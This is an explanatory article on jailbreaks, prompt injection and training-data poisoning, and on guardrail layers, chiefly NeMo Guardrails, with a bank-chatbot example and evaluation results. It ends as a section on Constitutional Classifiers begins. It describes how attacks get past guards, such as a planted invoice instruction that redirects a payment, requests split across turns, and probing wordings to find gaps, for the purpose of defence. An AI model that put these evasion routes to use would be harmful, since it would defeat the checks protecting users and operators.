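# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and training-data poisoning, and the programmable guardrails built against them

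## How language models are attacked, and what a guardrail layer is

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies build chatbots, search tools and office assistants on these models, and each company decides what its product should refuse to do. A bank, for example, may want its chatbot to explain overdraft fees but not help anyone forge a payslip. Attackers get past such limits in three main ways. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives what it should withhold. In a prompt injection, text that someone else has put in an email or web page makes the model follow that person's instructions. In training-data poisoning, an attacker puts text in the data the model will learn from. Developers often respond with a guardrail layer, which is software outside the model that checks,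 changes or blocks the model's inputs, outputs or actions.

### One token at a time

Before a model answers, it reads its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's message, any documents that the surrounding software has fetched and the results of any tools. All of this arrives as one sequence of tokens. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one token according to those scores and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in a context $c$ is therefore a product:

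$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, giving token $t$, with score $s_t$, the probability $e^{s_t}/\sum_u e^{s_u}$. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any finite string is possible, however unlikely. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a set of proofs about output filters, takes this as its premise. Developers often restrict the choice to the most likely tokens, which excludes rare ones at each step. But an attacker writes part of the context, which affects which tokens are likely.

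Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. It makes a refusal likely and a harmful answer unlikely, at least for the kinds of request the trainers thought to include, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier. Li and Fung's *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes research in which the token probabilities of a safety-trained model and an unsafe one differed most in the first few tokens of an answer. If that holds generally, a refusal depends largely on how the answer opens, which makes it a weak security control.

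The single sequence also makes it hard for the model to tell the developer's instructions from the user's input. Labels mark where one ends and the other begins, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only learned to give them weight. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) traces prompt injection to this architectural difficulty. Li and Fung compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. This fix does not work for an ordinary language model because it has only one input.

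### Three attacks on a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot in its app. The bank rents the model from an AI company and writes instructions for it. The chatbot reads customers' messages and the documents they upload, and it has tools for looking up balances and preparing transfers. Those tools make it an agent, which is a language model that can take actions as well as write text.

A jailbreak comes from the customer, through the prompt, during the conversation. Suppose the customer wants a convincing false payslip for a mortgage application. The model refuses a plain request, but a reworded one may succeed. Li and Fung summarise an analysis by Wei and colleagues that gives two reasons for this. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards the model both for following instructions and for avoiding harm, and the attacker words the request so that the two conflict. The second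 is mismatched generalisation, where the request takes a form that the model learned to understand in its general training but that the narrower safety training never covered. In both cases, the check that fails is the model's own disposition to refuse. In a plain chatbot, the damage is a piece of text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that in an agent, the same jailbreak can become a command to read, write or send something.

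In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads. For example, a fraudster sends the customer an invoice and includes, among its ordinary lines, an instruction for any software processing it to send the payment to a different account. The customer uploads the invoice and asks the chatbot to pay it. The user is the victim, and the attacker has never opened the app. Safety training helps little, because paying an invoice is a harmless request that the bank built the chatbot to carry out. The attack works because the model fails to separate the material it is working on from the instructions it should obey. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instruction, for example to make the chatbot ignore the bank's rule against quoting unapproved interest rates.

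Poisoning happens before the bank has a chatbot. The attacker can be anyone able to place text where a developer will collect it, such as on public web pages that the AI company gathers or in old customer chats that the bank uses to adapt the model. If enough pages give a false telephone number for the bank's fraud department, the trained model may repeat that number to a customer. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Because the customer's question and the documents in the context are innocent, a check on the input may find nothing.

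Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also apply the word "poisoning" to the documents a chatbot searches when it answers, its stored memories and the descriptions of its tools, so they think the bare term is too vague. A false statement slipped into the bank's help pages can mislead the chatbot within hours, with no training involved. If the planted text contains instructions, the attack is both a poisoning of the document store and a prompt injection. Real attacks often chain several techniques like this, which is why they don't treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive categories.

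### How surveys sort the risks

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) groups the major threats to language models under three headings: jailbreaks, prompt injection, and poisoning with backdoors. Other surveys use finer categories. *Safety at Scale* (2025), which reviews 574 technical papers on language, image and agent models, lists ten types of attack. These include jailbreaks, prompt injection, attacks that steal a model or its training data, and attacks that waste a model's energy and time. The survey combines poisoning and backdoors for each kind of model where both occur. About 60% of the papers it reviews concern attacks and 40% defences.

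The term "poisoning" has a settled meaning, but "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" do not. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a widely used toolkit for writing guardrails, treats the two as one thing, "prompt injection (or jailbreak) attacks". Li and Fung object to surveys that list them side by side, because they consider prompt injection a technique and jailbreaking an objective. Their own four categories are attacks through the prompt, attacks on training, misuse by malicious people, and risks that arise within autonomous agents, such as deception. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang keep both terms but allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that also take images, has no heading for prompt injection. Its "adversarial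 attacks" category includes some doctored images that make an agent leak conversations, which many other authors would call injections.

Outside universities, the usual reference is a list of ten risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition lists, in order, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the vector databases used for retrieval, and improper handling of outputs. The list has no entry for jailbreaks. In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* described jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and noted that people often use the terms interchangeably.

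| Source | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety at Scale* | a type of its own | a type of its own | one type together with backdoors |
| Li and Fung | a goal | the technique behind attacks at the prompt | part of attacks on training |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | a subclass or goal of prompt injection | direct, or indirect through external content | several types, according to the data affected |
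| 2026 OWASP list, in SC Media | no entry | rank 1 | rank 5 |

OWASP ranks prompt injection first based more on judgement than on counted cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that a ranking by raw incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the database cannot show whether this is the reason or such attacks are simply uncommon. Much of the research has been on other attacks. In *Safety at Scale*, the most studied are jailbreaks, backdoors and adversarial inputs (inputs changed slightly to make a model err), though that tally includes image models.

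Li and Fung are right about the logic, but someone choosing a defence mostly needs to know who the attacker is and what they can access, and a scheme of techniques and goals hides this. For example, the bank can suspend a customer who keeps asking for forged payslips but not the author of an invoice. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by their access and recommend quite different defences for each group. Against a hostile user, they list refusal training, limits on the number of requests, and filters on the output. Against someone who controls outside content, they list labels that record where a text came from, lists of approved sources, and the smallest possible set of permissions for the model. Against someone who can write into the training data, they mainly list records of the data's origin and scans for poisoned examples. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li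 and colleagues, 2026) also organises attacks by the attacker's access, and adds how much the attacked system can do by itself and how far the harm spreads.

### What a guardrail layer is

In *Large Language Model Safety*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) define guardrails as programmable constraints or rules that sit between users and language models. They add that developers usually impose these through the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Because the model reads the system prompt as text, an injected instruction carries nearly as much weight. In the stricter sense, a guardrail layer is separate software that runs regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. The survey lists classifiers, models trained to sort text into allowed and forbidden, under monitoring rather than guardrails. Most later writing counts them as guardrails; *guardscope*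 (2026), for example, uses the term for toolkits, classifiers and checkers of agents' actions.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of guardrails against jailbreaks, put the idea formally. Let $G$ be the guardrail and $X$ the text it inspects, either the prompt or the model's response $R$. The guardrail returns a verdict, allow or block, and a block replaces the response with a safe one. A jailbreak succeeds only if

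$$\text{Assess}(G, X)=\text{allow} \;\wedge\; \text{Judge}(R)=\text{harmful}$$

To succeed, an attacker has to get past both the model's safety training and the guardrail with the same attempt. If each failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in a hundred. The failures are probably not independent, though, because a wording unlike anything in the safety training may also be unlike anything the guardrail's makers anticipated.

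A guardrail layer can intervene at four points. It can check the customer's message before the model receives it and stop the payslip request there, which also saves the cost of running the model. It can inspect retrieved content, such as the invoice or help page, before it enters the context, and drop passages that look like instructions or refuse sources outside an approved list. It can check the draft answer before the customer sees it and catch another customer's account number or a telephone number that does not belong to the bank. Poisoning is likely to show first in the draft answer, because the attacker acted long before the conversation and the input may look normal. Wang and colleagues recognise a fourth point, during the model's computation. Some guardrails there read the model's internal state, which a bank usually cannot do if it rents the model through an online service.

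The fourth point is the action. When the chatbot prepares a transfer, the layer can compare the account number with the customer's saved payees and require the customer to confirm a new one. The layer doesn't need to understand the invoice to do this. *AgentTrust* (2026) contrasts this with Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, whose verdict on a command that erases a disk depends on the surrounding words, not on the command being irreversible. Checks on actions have become more important as models have gained tools. In the announcement of OWASP's 2026 list (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, asks developers to assume that a model will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

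Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways the layer can reach a decision at any of these points. One is a fixed rule that matches a pattern or compares values, for example by blocking any output that contains a card number or holding any transfer above £1,000. Fixed rules are fast and predictable. They work well for amounts and account numbers but badly for meaning, because an attacker can respell, translate or rephrase a forbidden request without changing what it means. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call filtering by words alone fragile for this reason.

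A trained classifier generalises from examples, so it can recognise a request for a forged payslip even if the request doesn't use those words. Its errors are harder to foresee, and they can affect some groups of people more than others. Shi and colleagues cite research on Perspective API, a public tool for scoring toxic comments, which gave higher toxicity scores to text containing terms for racial or gender identity, or phrases associated with African American English. A bank that installed such a classifier without testing it could block some customers' requests more often than others' because of how they write.

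The last option is a second language model, which the developer gives a written policy and the text to check. It can assess a long conversation and handle cases that nobody labelled in advance, but each check requires another model run. It also has the same weakness as the model it protects, because the attacker's text becomes part of its context. In practice, the last two options overlap. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta trained further to act as a classifier, and its users can supply their own categories.

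### Why put the checks outside the model

Convenience is a large part of the case for guardrail layers. Rebedea and colleagues observe that training rules into a model requires a large set of human-rated responses for each rule, and that users cannot easily change the rules once the model is running. If a new kind of payment fraud appears, the bank can add a rail (one rule in a guardrail layer) the same day. To train the same rule into the model, the bank would first have to collect rated examples, and it can train a rented model further only through whatever service the AI company offers. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point that defences that need retraining can be unsuitable because they are expensive and many models are closed-source.

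Requirements also differ between applications. Dong and colleagues note that AI regulation varies by country and that privacy may matter less inside a company than in public. The bank's chatbot should say nothing about which shares to buy, but an investment firm's research assistant built on the same model may have to discuss mostly that, so one round of safety training by the model's maker cannot suit both.

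The third argument is that people can inspect an external rule. An auditor can read the line that holds transfers above £1,000, and an engineer can test it in isolation. This is true of fixed rules but much less so of the other two kinds. A classifier is itself a trained network, often far smaller than the model it guards, but its reasons are obscure and changing what it recognises usually means retraining it. A second language model is given its policy in plain English, which anyone can read and edit, but an auditor can't tell from the policy what verdict the model will reach. Fixed rules are therefore the easiest to inspect, but they are also the least able to judge meaning. Dong and colleagues add that existing guardrails seldom come with any guarantee, and they expect a continuing cycle of attack and defence unless that changes.

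### Two kinds of error

A guardrail can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless request. The usual measure of the first failure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues measure the second with the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. Companies that run guardrails on live traffic often cannot compute the false positive rate, because nobody has labelled which messages are harmless. They can instead measure the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the guardrail marks as forbidden, rightly or wrongly.

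Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts. These figures are invented, but attacks are typically a small share of messages. The bank can set its classifier to be lenient or strict.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the guardrail stops, of 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Remaining attacks the model itself refuses | 4 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | 6% | 1% |
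| Harmless messages blocked, of 99,900 | 999 | 4,995 |
| Flag rate | 1.09% | 5.09% |

Because attacks are rare, almost all the messages the guardrail blocks come from ordinary customers, about 92 of every 100 even on the lenient setting. Each day, the strict setting prevents five more successful attacks than the lenient one but also blocks 3,996 more harmless messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attack can do. Blocking that many wouldn't be justified if the attacks only produced rude poems, but it might be if they emptied customers' accounts. The guardrail also delays each answer and uses extra memory, both of which Wang and colleagues measure.

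The attack success rate is also measured per attempt, and attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An adaptive attacker, who observes how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly, should do better. The bank can limit the number of attempts by the customer who wants a payslip if it suspends accounts after a few flags, but the fraudster with the invoice has no account to suspend and can send the same invoice to a thousand customers.

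## NeMo Guardrails: writing rules for a chatbot as a program

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA that lets developers write a chatbot's rules as short programs. Cohen announced it in *Right on Track* as a way to keep applications accurate, appropriate, on topic and secure. Rebedea and colleagues described the design and the first tests in October 2023, and "programmable" has since become a standard word for guardrails of this kind. The toolkit suits a bank that knows exactly what its chatbot should do when a customer asks for investment advice. Most of its weaknesses arise because it is less help in recognising such a request.

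### Embedded rails and programmable rails

Rebedea and colleagues call a rule that the model learned in training an embedded rail. A refusal to help with forgery is usually an embedded rail. A programmable rail is a rule that a developer writes in a file. A separate program, the runtime, applies it while the chatbot is in use. The runtime is a proxy, so every message between the user and the model passes through it. A developer can therefore switch to another company's model and keep the same rules, but would have to test them again because they work better with some models than with others.

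NeMo Guardrails is based partly on an older kind of chatbot, whose designers listed in advance every intent (a thing the customer might want) and every reply. A component called a dialogue manager picked the next reply. Such a chatbot always followed its script, but it took a lot of work to build and couldn't handle a request outside the list. A language model can handle almost any request, but it doesn't follow a script. NeMo Guardrails uses a dialogue manager for the topics the developer cares about and leaves the rest of the conversation to the model.

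### One message through the runtime

Suppose the bank has decided that its chatbot must not advise on shares, and a customer types, "My brother says airlines are cheap at the moment. Is he right?" A filter that looks for the word "shares" would miss this question.

The runtime first has the model turn the message into a canonical form, a short phrase in plain English that captures its meaning, such as `ask which shares to buy`. The developer has written some canonical forms, with sample messages under each. The runtime keeps these in a vector database, which stores each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It finds the samples nearest to the customer's message and puts them in a prompt, along with general instructions, a sample conversation and the real conversation so far. The sample prompt that Rebedea and colleagues print uses the five nearest.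 The model then follows the pattern of the samples to write a form for the new message. It can write a form that the developer never thought of, whereas older chatbots used a closed list of intents.

The dialogue manager then looks for a flow, a scripted sequence of steps, that begins with this form. If it finds one, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise the model proposes one, using similar flows as examples. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets. If a customer wants a flight instead, the model should propose similar steps. This is useful for a travel company, but a bank may not want its chatbot to go beyond the scripted flows. A question about cryptocurrency might get the form `ask about cryptocurrency`, which no flow mentions, so whether the chatbot declines to answer would depend on the model.

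Last, the model writes the reply that the next step calls for, unless the developer has fixed the wording. The runtime uses a temperature of zero for the canonical form and the next step, so the model always picks the most likely token. For the reply, it uses a temperature of 0.7 or 1, which adds some randomness and makes the chatbot sound less mechanical.

### A flow for the bank

Developers write flows in Colang, a small language that mixes English phrases with the layout of Python, a common programming language. The bank's rule about shares could look like this:

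```
define user ask which shares to buy
  "Should I put my savings into oil companies?"
  "Is this a good week to buy bank shares?"
```

define bot decline share advice
  "I can't recommend particular shares."

define flow share advice
  user ask which shares to buy
  bot decline share advice
  $open = execute adviser_line_open
  if $open
    bot offer call with adviser
```

The first line names a canonical form for something a customer might say, and the two lines under it are sample messages, not a list of banned sentences. When a new message arrives, the runtime searches these samples to show the model what belongs under this form. The next two lines fix the wording of the refusal, so the model never composes it.

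The flow starts at `define flow`. Its first step triggers the flow when the customer's message has received the form `ask which shares to buy`. The second step always makes the chatbot send the refusal. The line with `execute` then runs a Python function that the bank's programmers would write to check whether a human adviser is on duty, and stores the answer as `$open`. If someone is on duty, the last line makes the chatbot offer a call. The developer has given no wording for that offer, so the model writes it.

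### Topical rails and execution rails

Most of this flow is what Rebedea and colleagues call a topical rail, which controls the conversation's topic and the order of its steps. An execution rail, such as the `execute` line, calls code that can check the user's message or the model's answer. The toolkit came with several such safety checks.

The input rail, also called the jailbreak rail, prompts a language model to judge whether the user's message would lead a model to break moderation policies. The output rail prompts a language model to judge whether the draft answer is legal, ethical and harmless. Both prompts call for a yes or no answer. In the sample flows, the chatbot removes its last message if either check fails. If the input check fails, it then also tells the user that the request broke the rules.

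The fact-checking rail is for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. It prompts a language model to judge whether the document supports the draft answer. If the bank's help page lists an overdraft fee of £5 and the draft gives £15, the model should judge the draft unsupported, and the sample flow then replaces it with a message that the chatbot doesn't know the answer.

When there is no document to check against, the hallucination rail puts the same question to the model several times at a high temperature and checks whether one of the answers agrees with the rest. This relies on the model inventing a different detail each time it guesses, so it misses errors that the model repeats consistently. If someone had poisoned the training data with a false telephone number for the bank's fraud department, the model might well give that number in every answer and pass. The fact-checking rail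 could catch the error if the right number was on the help page.

### The 2023 experiments

To test topical rails, Rebedea and colleagues used a public set of banking questions with 77 intents. They turned each intent into a canonical form with a simple flow and tested 231 messages, at most three per intent. With the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the chatbot took the right next step 84% of the time. With only one sample message per form, the share of messages that got exactly the right form fell from 77% to 50%, and the researchers recommend at least three samples per form. A newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo, produced the exact form only 38% of the time because it often worded the form differently. Accepting forms with a similar meaning raised this to 73%.

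For the moderation rails they used 200 prompts, half harmful and half helpful.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | close to 99% | 2% |

The rails helped the weaker model most. Without them, text-davinci-003 answered about three quarters of the harmful prompts, yet it flagged 87% of such prompts when the input rail was used to check whether they were harmful. Evidently the model already had much of the knowledge needed to refuse, and a separate question brought it out. gpt-3.5-turbo had little room to improve, and the share of harmful prompts blocked rose from 93% to 99%, or about six more prompts out of a hundred. The 2% of helpful prompts blocked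 is only two prompts, too few for a good estimate, but at that rate the bank from the previous section would block about 2,000 of its 99,900 harmless messages a day.

The harmful prompts were also a fixed set. Rebedea and colleagues picked those with the highest harm scores from a collection Anthropic had published in 2022, in which people tried to get harmful answers out of earlier models. The people who wrote these prompts had never seen the toolkit, so the test included no attackers who adapted to it. The 99% is a fair measure of how well the rails stop old attacks, but not of the chance of stopping a determined person.

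The fact-checking test used questions and answers from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions with source texts. The researchers had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into similar ones that the source did not support, then mixed equal numbers of both kinds. The rail judged about 80% of them correctly with either gpt-3.5-turbo or text-davinci-003, where guessing would give 50%. An error rate of one in five is still high for subjects such as mortgages. The rail was better at spotting unsupported answers with gpt-3.5-turbo and better at accepting supported ones with text-davinci-003.

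The evidence for the hallucination rail is weaker still. The test used 20 questions with a false premise, such as one about the founding of an undersea city that doesn't exist. On its own, text-davinci-003 identified none of them as unanswerable, and the rail intercepted 70%. For gpt-3.5-turbo, adding the rail raised the share caught from 65% (13 questions) to 95% (19). The paper's appendix gives the gain as 25%, which would be one question fewer if it means percentage points. The test also included no answerable questions, so a rail that intercepted everything would have scored 100%.

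### What the rails cost

Turning a message into a form, choosing the next step and writing the reply can each take a call to the model, and the calls must run in sequence because each needs the previous result. Rebedea and colleagues estimated that a reply takes about three times as long and costs about three times as much as a normal call. Moderation rails add more calls, and the hallucination rail needs several extra samples and a call to judge the answer. Rebedea and colleagues expected falling prices and small models to reduce the delay and expense, and noted that falcon-7b-instruct, a free model small enough to run on modest hardware, already handled topical rails well.

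According to *github NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.6.0*, the first beta release offered two faster ways to process conversations. One generates the message's canonical form, the next step and the reply in a single call to the language model. The other compares the message with stored samples by similarity. This second method no longer uses the model to interpret the message, which was the main reason for having one.

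Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to avoid using the toolkit on its own where possible, especially for safety, and to combine it with a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. They describe their example applications as demonstrations of how to build rails, not as finished safety features. They are more confident about topical rails. They consider the toolkit a workable solution there without extra mechanisms, because nobody can train a special model for every company's list of forbidden topics.

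### An exact rule with an inexact trigger

The bank's flow fixes what happens after a customer asks which shares to buy, but a language model decides whether the customer has asked that, and it can be wrong. Similarly, the moderation rails always block anything judged bad, but that judgment is a model's answer to a single question and can also be wrong.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a paper on enforcing policies for generative AI, describes both steps as stochastic, or subject to chance: the toolkit picks the most relevant policy by searching for near neighbours, then enforces it by prompting a model. At a temperature of zero, though, the model will usually treat the same message in the same way, so the main problem is probably that the developer can't foresee which small changes in wording will move a message from one form to another. "Are airlines cheap?" and "Would you call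 airlines cheap?" may end up in different flows. No one can tell this from reading the Colang file, but an attacker can discover it by trying different wordings.

A rail that works by asking a model a question is also open to attack, because that model reads the attacker's text. If the same model also writes the chatbot's replies, as in the 2023 tests, wording that misleads it in one job has a good chance of misleading it in the other.

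The software also has to interpret the model's verdict. In the Python code that Rebedea and colleagues published for the output rail, the program blocked the chatbot's answer if the verdict contained the letters "no". Every other verdict counted as permission, even an empty or garbled one. A rambling approval containing the word "not" would have blocked a harmless answer. NVIDIA later fixed this bug, but it shows how much the check relies on the model answering in one word.

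Each moderation rail checks only one message or one answer, so an attacker who spreads a request over several harmless-looking messages may never send one that should be flagged. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) criticizes application frameworks in general for checking inputs and outputs locally without enforcing a condition over a whole sequence of events. It adds that the guarantee is only as good as each individual check. Flows keep track of a conversation, so a developer could write a rule that spans several turns, but each turn would still have to be matched to the right canonical form. If each match were right 84% of the time, and the errors were independent, a flow that depended on three in a row would work as intended about 59% of the time.

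### The toolkit in 2026

NVIDIA still develops NeMo Guardrails. Pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* page lists version 0.25.0 as released on 19 November 2026 and shows about 479,000 downloads of the package in 30 days. The number of users is much smaller, because the count includes automated builds, which may download the package afresh each time. Some users get the toolkit from other companies. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a version that runs as a service and can check a retrieved document or a tool's result without generating a reply.

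The names of the rails have changed. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* now lists five:

| Rail | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Input | the user's message, before the model reads it |
| Retrieval | documents, before they enter the context |
| Dialog | the course of the conversation |
| Execution | calls to tools, with their arguments and results |
| Output | the model's answer, before the user sees it |

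Topical rails are now called dialog rails. In 2023, "execution rail" covered any rail that ran code, including moderation, but it now means only a check on tools. Rails can edit text as well as block it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes definitions from NVIDIA in which an input rail may rephrase a message or mask personal data in it, and a retrieval rail may drop one passage from a document and keep the others.

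NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common, and recent work on the toolkit has largely focused on them. Version 0.21.0 added an engine that runs these rails in parallel, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Version 0.22.0 extended it to streamed answers, which the user sees while the model is still writing, and to models that reason before they answer. The faster engine cannot run some rails that depend on Colang. Scripted conversation, the most original part of the 2023 design, is now one option among several.

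Developers also rely less on plain questions to a general model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* offers ready-made rails that use models NVIDIA trained for safety, free models from other developers, paid services, or the old self-check prompts. NVIDIA has trained separate models for content safety, keeping to a topic and detecting jailbreaks, as Rebedea and colleagues had hoped it would. In September 2026, it launched a separate platform for AI agents that access a company's systems. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI* (Bosch, 2026) describes the platform as a combination of software containment and independent hardware monitoring.

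Version 0.24.0 lets each rail return an explicit decision to allow, block or change the text, and removes the older mechanism that inferred a decision from a true-or-false value or a number. In the newer engine, an unreadable content-safety verdict now raises an error instead of counting as a pass. A developer can also set up several self-check rails, each with its own question and model, which run in order until one blocks. Using a different model as the judge makes it less likely that the same wording will fool both the chatbot and the judge.

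*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of the default self-check rails for use in security operations centres, where a language model may read computer logs and suggest how to respond to intruders. Intruders can write text that ends up in those logs, so the input rail has to let through lines that describe an attack and stop lines that contain instructions for the model. The researchers hid 200 attack prompts from public collections in realistic log entries, further disguised 50 of them, and added 1,000 ordinary entries. They adapted the rails' wording to security logs but did not tune it to the test.

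Without the rails, the model flagged 25% of the attacks when asked to classify the entries. With the rails, the same model caught 94.5% and blocked one ordinary entry out of 1,000. It missed one of the disguised prompts and ten prompts from a single collection, which the rail classed as ambiguous. Since the model was the same, the gain came from the rails, mostly from asking it a better question. That is encouraging, but a developer who words the question badly could end up much nearer to 25% with a Colang file that looks just as strict. This test also used a fixed set of attacks.

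An entry that passed all the checks needed three calls, and the rails raised the median time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class Apple computer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the toolkit, since the 0.31 seconds were for a very short verdict, and a chatbot writing a full reply would take longer even without the rails. Koutidis and colleagues consider 14 seconds acceptable where a person reviews each action and far too slow for checking a login. They also tried using a much smaller model to send only suspicious entries through the full rails. This cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58% because the small model let many of them through.

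### Policies in place of programs

To write rules in Colang, a compliance officer has to learn a programming language or explain each rule to someone who knows one. Several later products let the developer set a policy without writing a program, most simply by choosing from a menu. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presents a platform in which each request to the guardrail specifies which categories of unsafe content to look for and how sensitive to be. A bank could look for data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a site for fiction writers could turn off the politics category.

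The sensitivity setting uses the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens. The guard model has to begin its verdict with either "safe" or "unsafe". If $z_s$ and $z_u$ are the scores of those two tokens, the software computes

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_s}+e^{z_u}}$$

and flags the text if this is at least $\tau$, a threshold between 0 and 1. A message with $p_{\text{unsafe}}=0.4$ is flagged when $\tau=0.3$ and passes when $\tau=0.5$. The bank can thus trade missed attacks for blocked customers by changing one number, without retraining anything. It would still have to find a good value by testing on its own messages, since nothing guarantees that 40% of the messages scoring 0.4 are really unsafe.

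Wang and Li measure accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags). On six English sets of prompts, their model averages 87.1, against 84.3 for the best version of Qwen3Guard, which has a strict and a loose mode. Qwen3Guard's results support adjustable policies more strongly than the three-point lead does. On one set it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on another it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The better mode differs because the people who labelled the two sets defined "unsafe" differently. The platform is also fast, finishing 95% of its checks within 275 milliseconds.

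If a bank needs a rule that isn't on the menu, it can use a guard model that reads a policy written in ordinary English. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced one that can give a quick verdict or reason first, and that can explain its decision. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge the behaviour of agents under policies of 1 to 100 rules. The mid-sized model is right 89.3% of the time on AdaGuard's own test but 71.8% on DynaGuard's, so a good score on one set of policies may not carry over to another. Reasoning helps, but in the measurements reported in *LPG* (2026), guards that write it out run more than ten times slower than those that don't.

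These products remove the need to program, but they are less exact than a program. In Colang, a model interprets only the trigger. With a written policy, the model also has to work out how the rules fit together, for instance that the ban on discussing shares has an exception for customers who already hold an investment account. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this, using 1,000 conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty. Models had to list every rule that the conversation broke. The easiest policies have about 16 separate rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level rewrites the policy using invented concepts that the model cannot know from training.

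| Share of cases with exactly the right list | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 was the best general model overall in the test, though stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open model from OpenAI made for applying written policies. The scoring is harsh because a typical conversation breaks about six rules and a single mistake makes the whole list wrong. A bank that only wants to know whether to block a message could tolerate many of these mistakes. Some of the apparent errors may also be errors in the labels, since language models wrote the test and voted on the correct answers. Human experts checked a sample and agreed with the labels over 90% of the time. But a drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is too large for the scoring to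 explain.

The models made mistakes like those seen with the bank's chatbot. They matched a keyword without checking who had said it, and sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had made. They also applied exceptions too readily, because one phrase resembled the condition.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the model about one rule at a time instead of giving it the whole policy. They showed it only the parts of the policy relevant to that rule and used ordinary software to combine the answers. On policies with exceptions and conditions, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, and GPT-5.5 from 35.3% to 51.5%. This takes one call per rule, or about 29 calls per conversation. Someone also has to work out beforehand how the rules affect one another, which is much the same work as writing a flow.

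## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a trained filter against jailbreaks

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, protects its most capable models with Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains from a written policy. It built them to stop jailbreaks on a few subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, where an answer could help someone kill large numbers of people. It published the first version in early 2025 and, in 2026, a version that needs much less compute.

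### Why safety training leaves gaps

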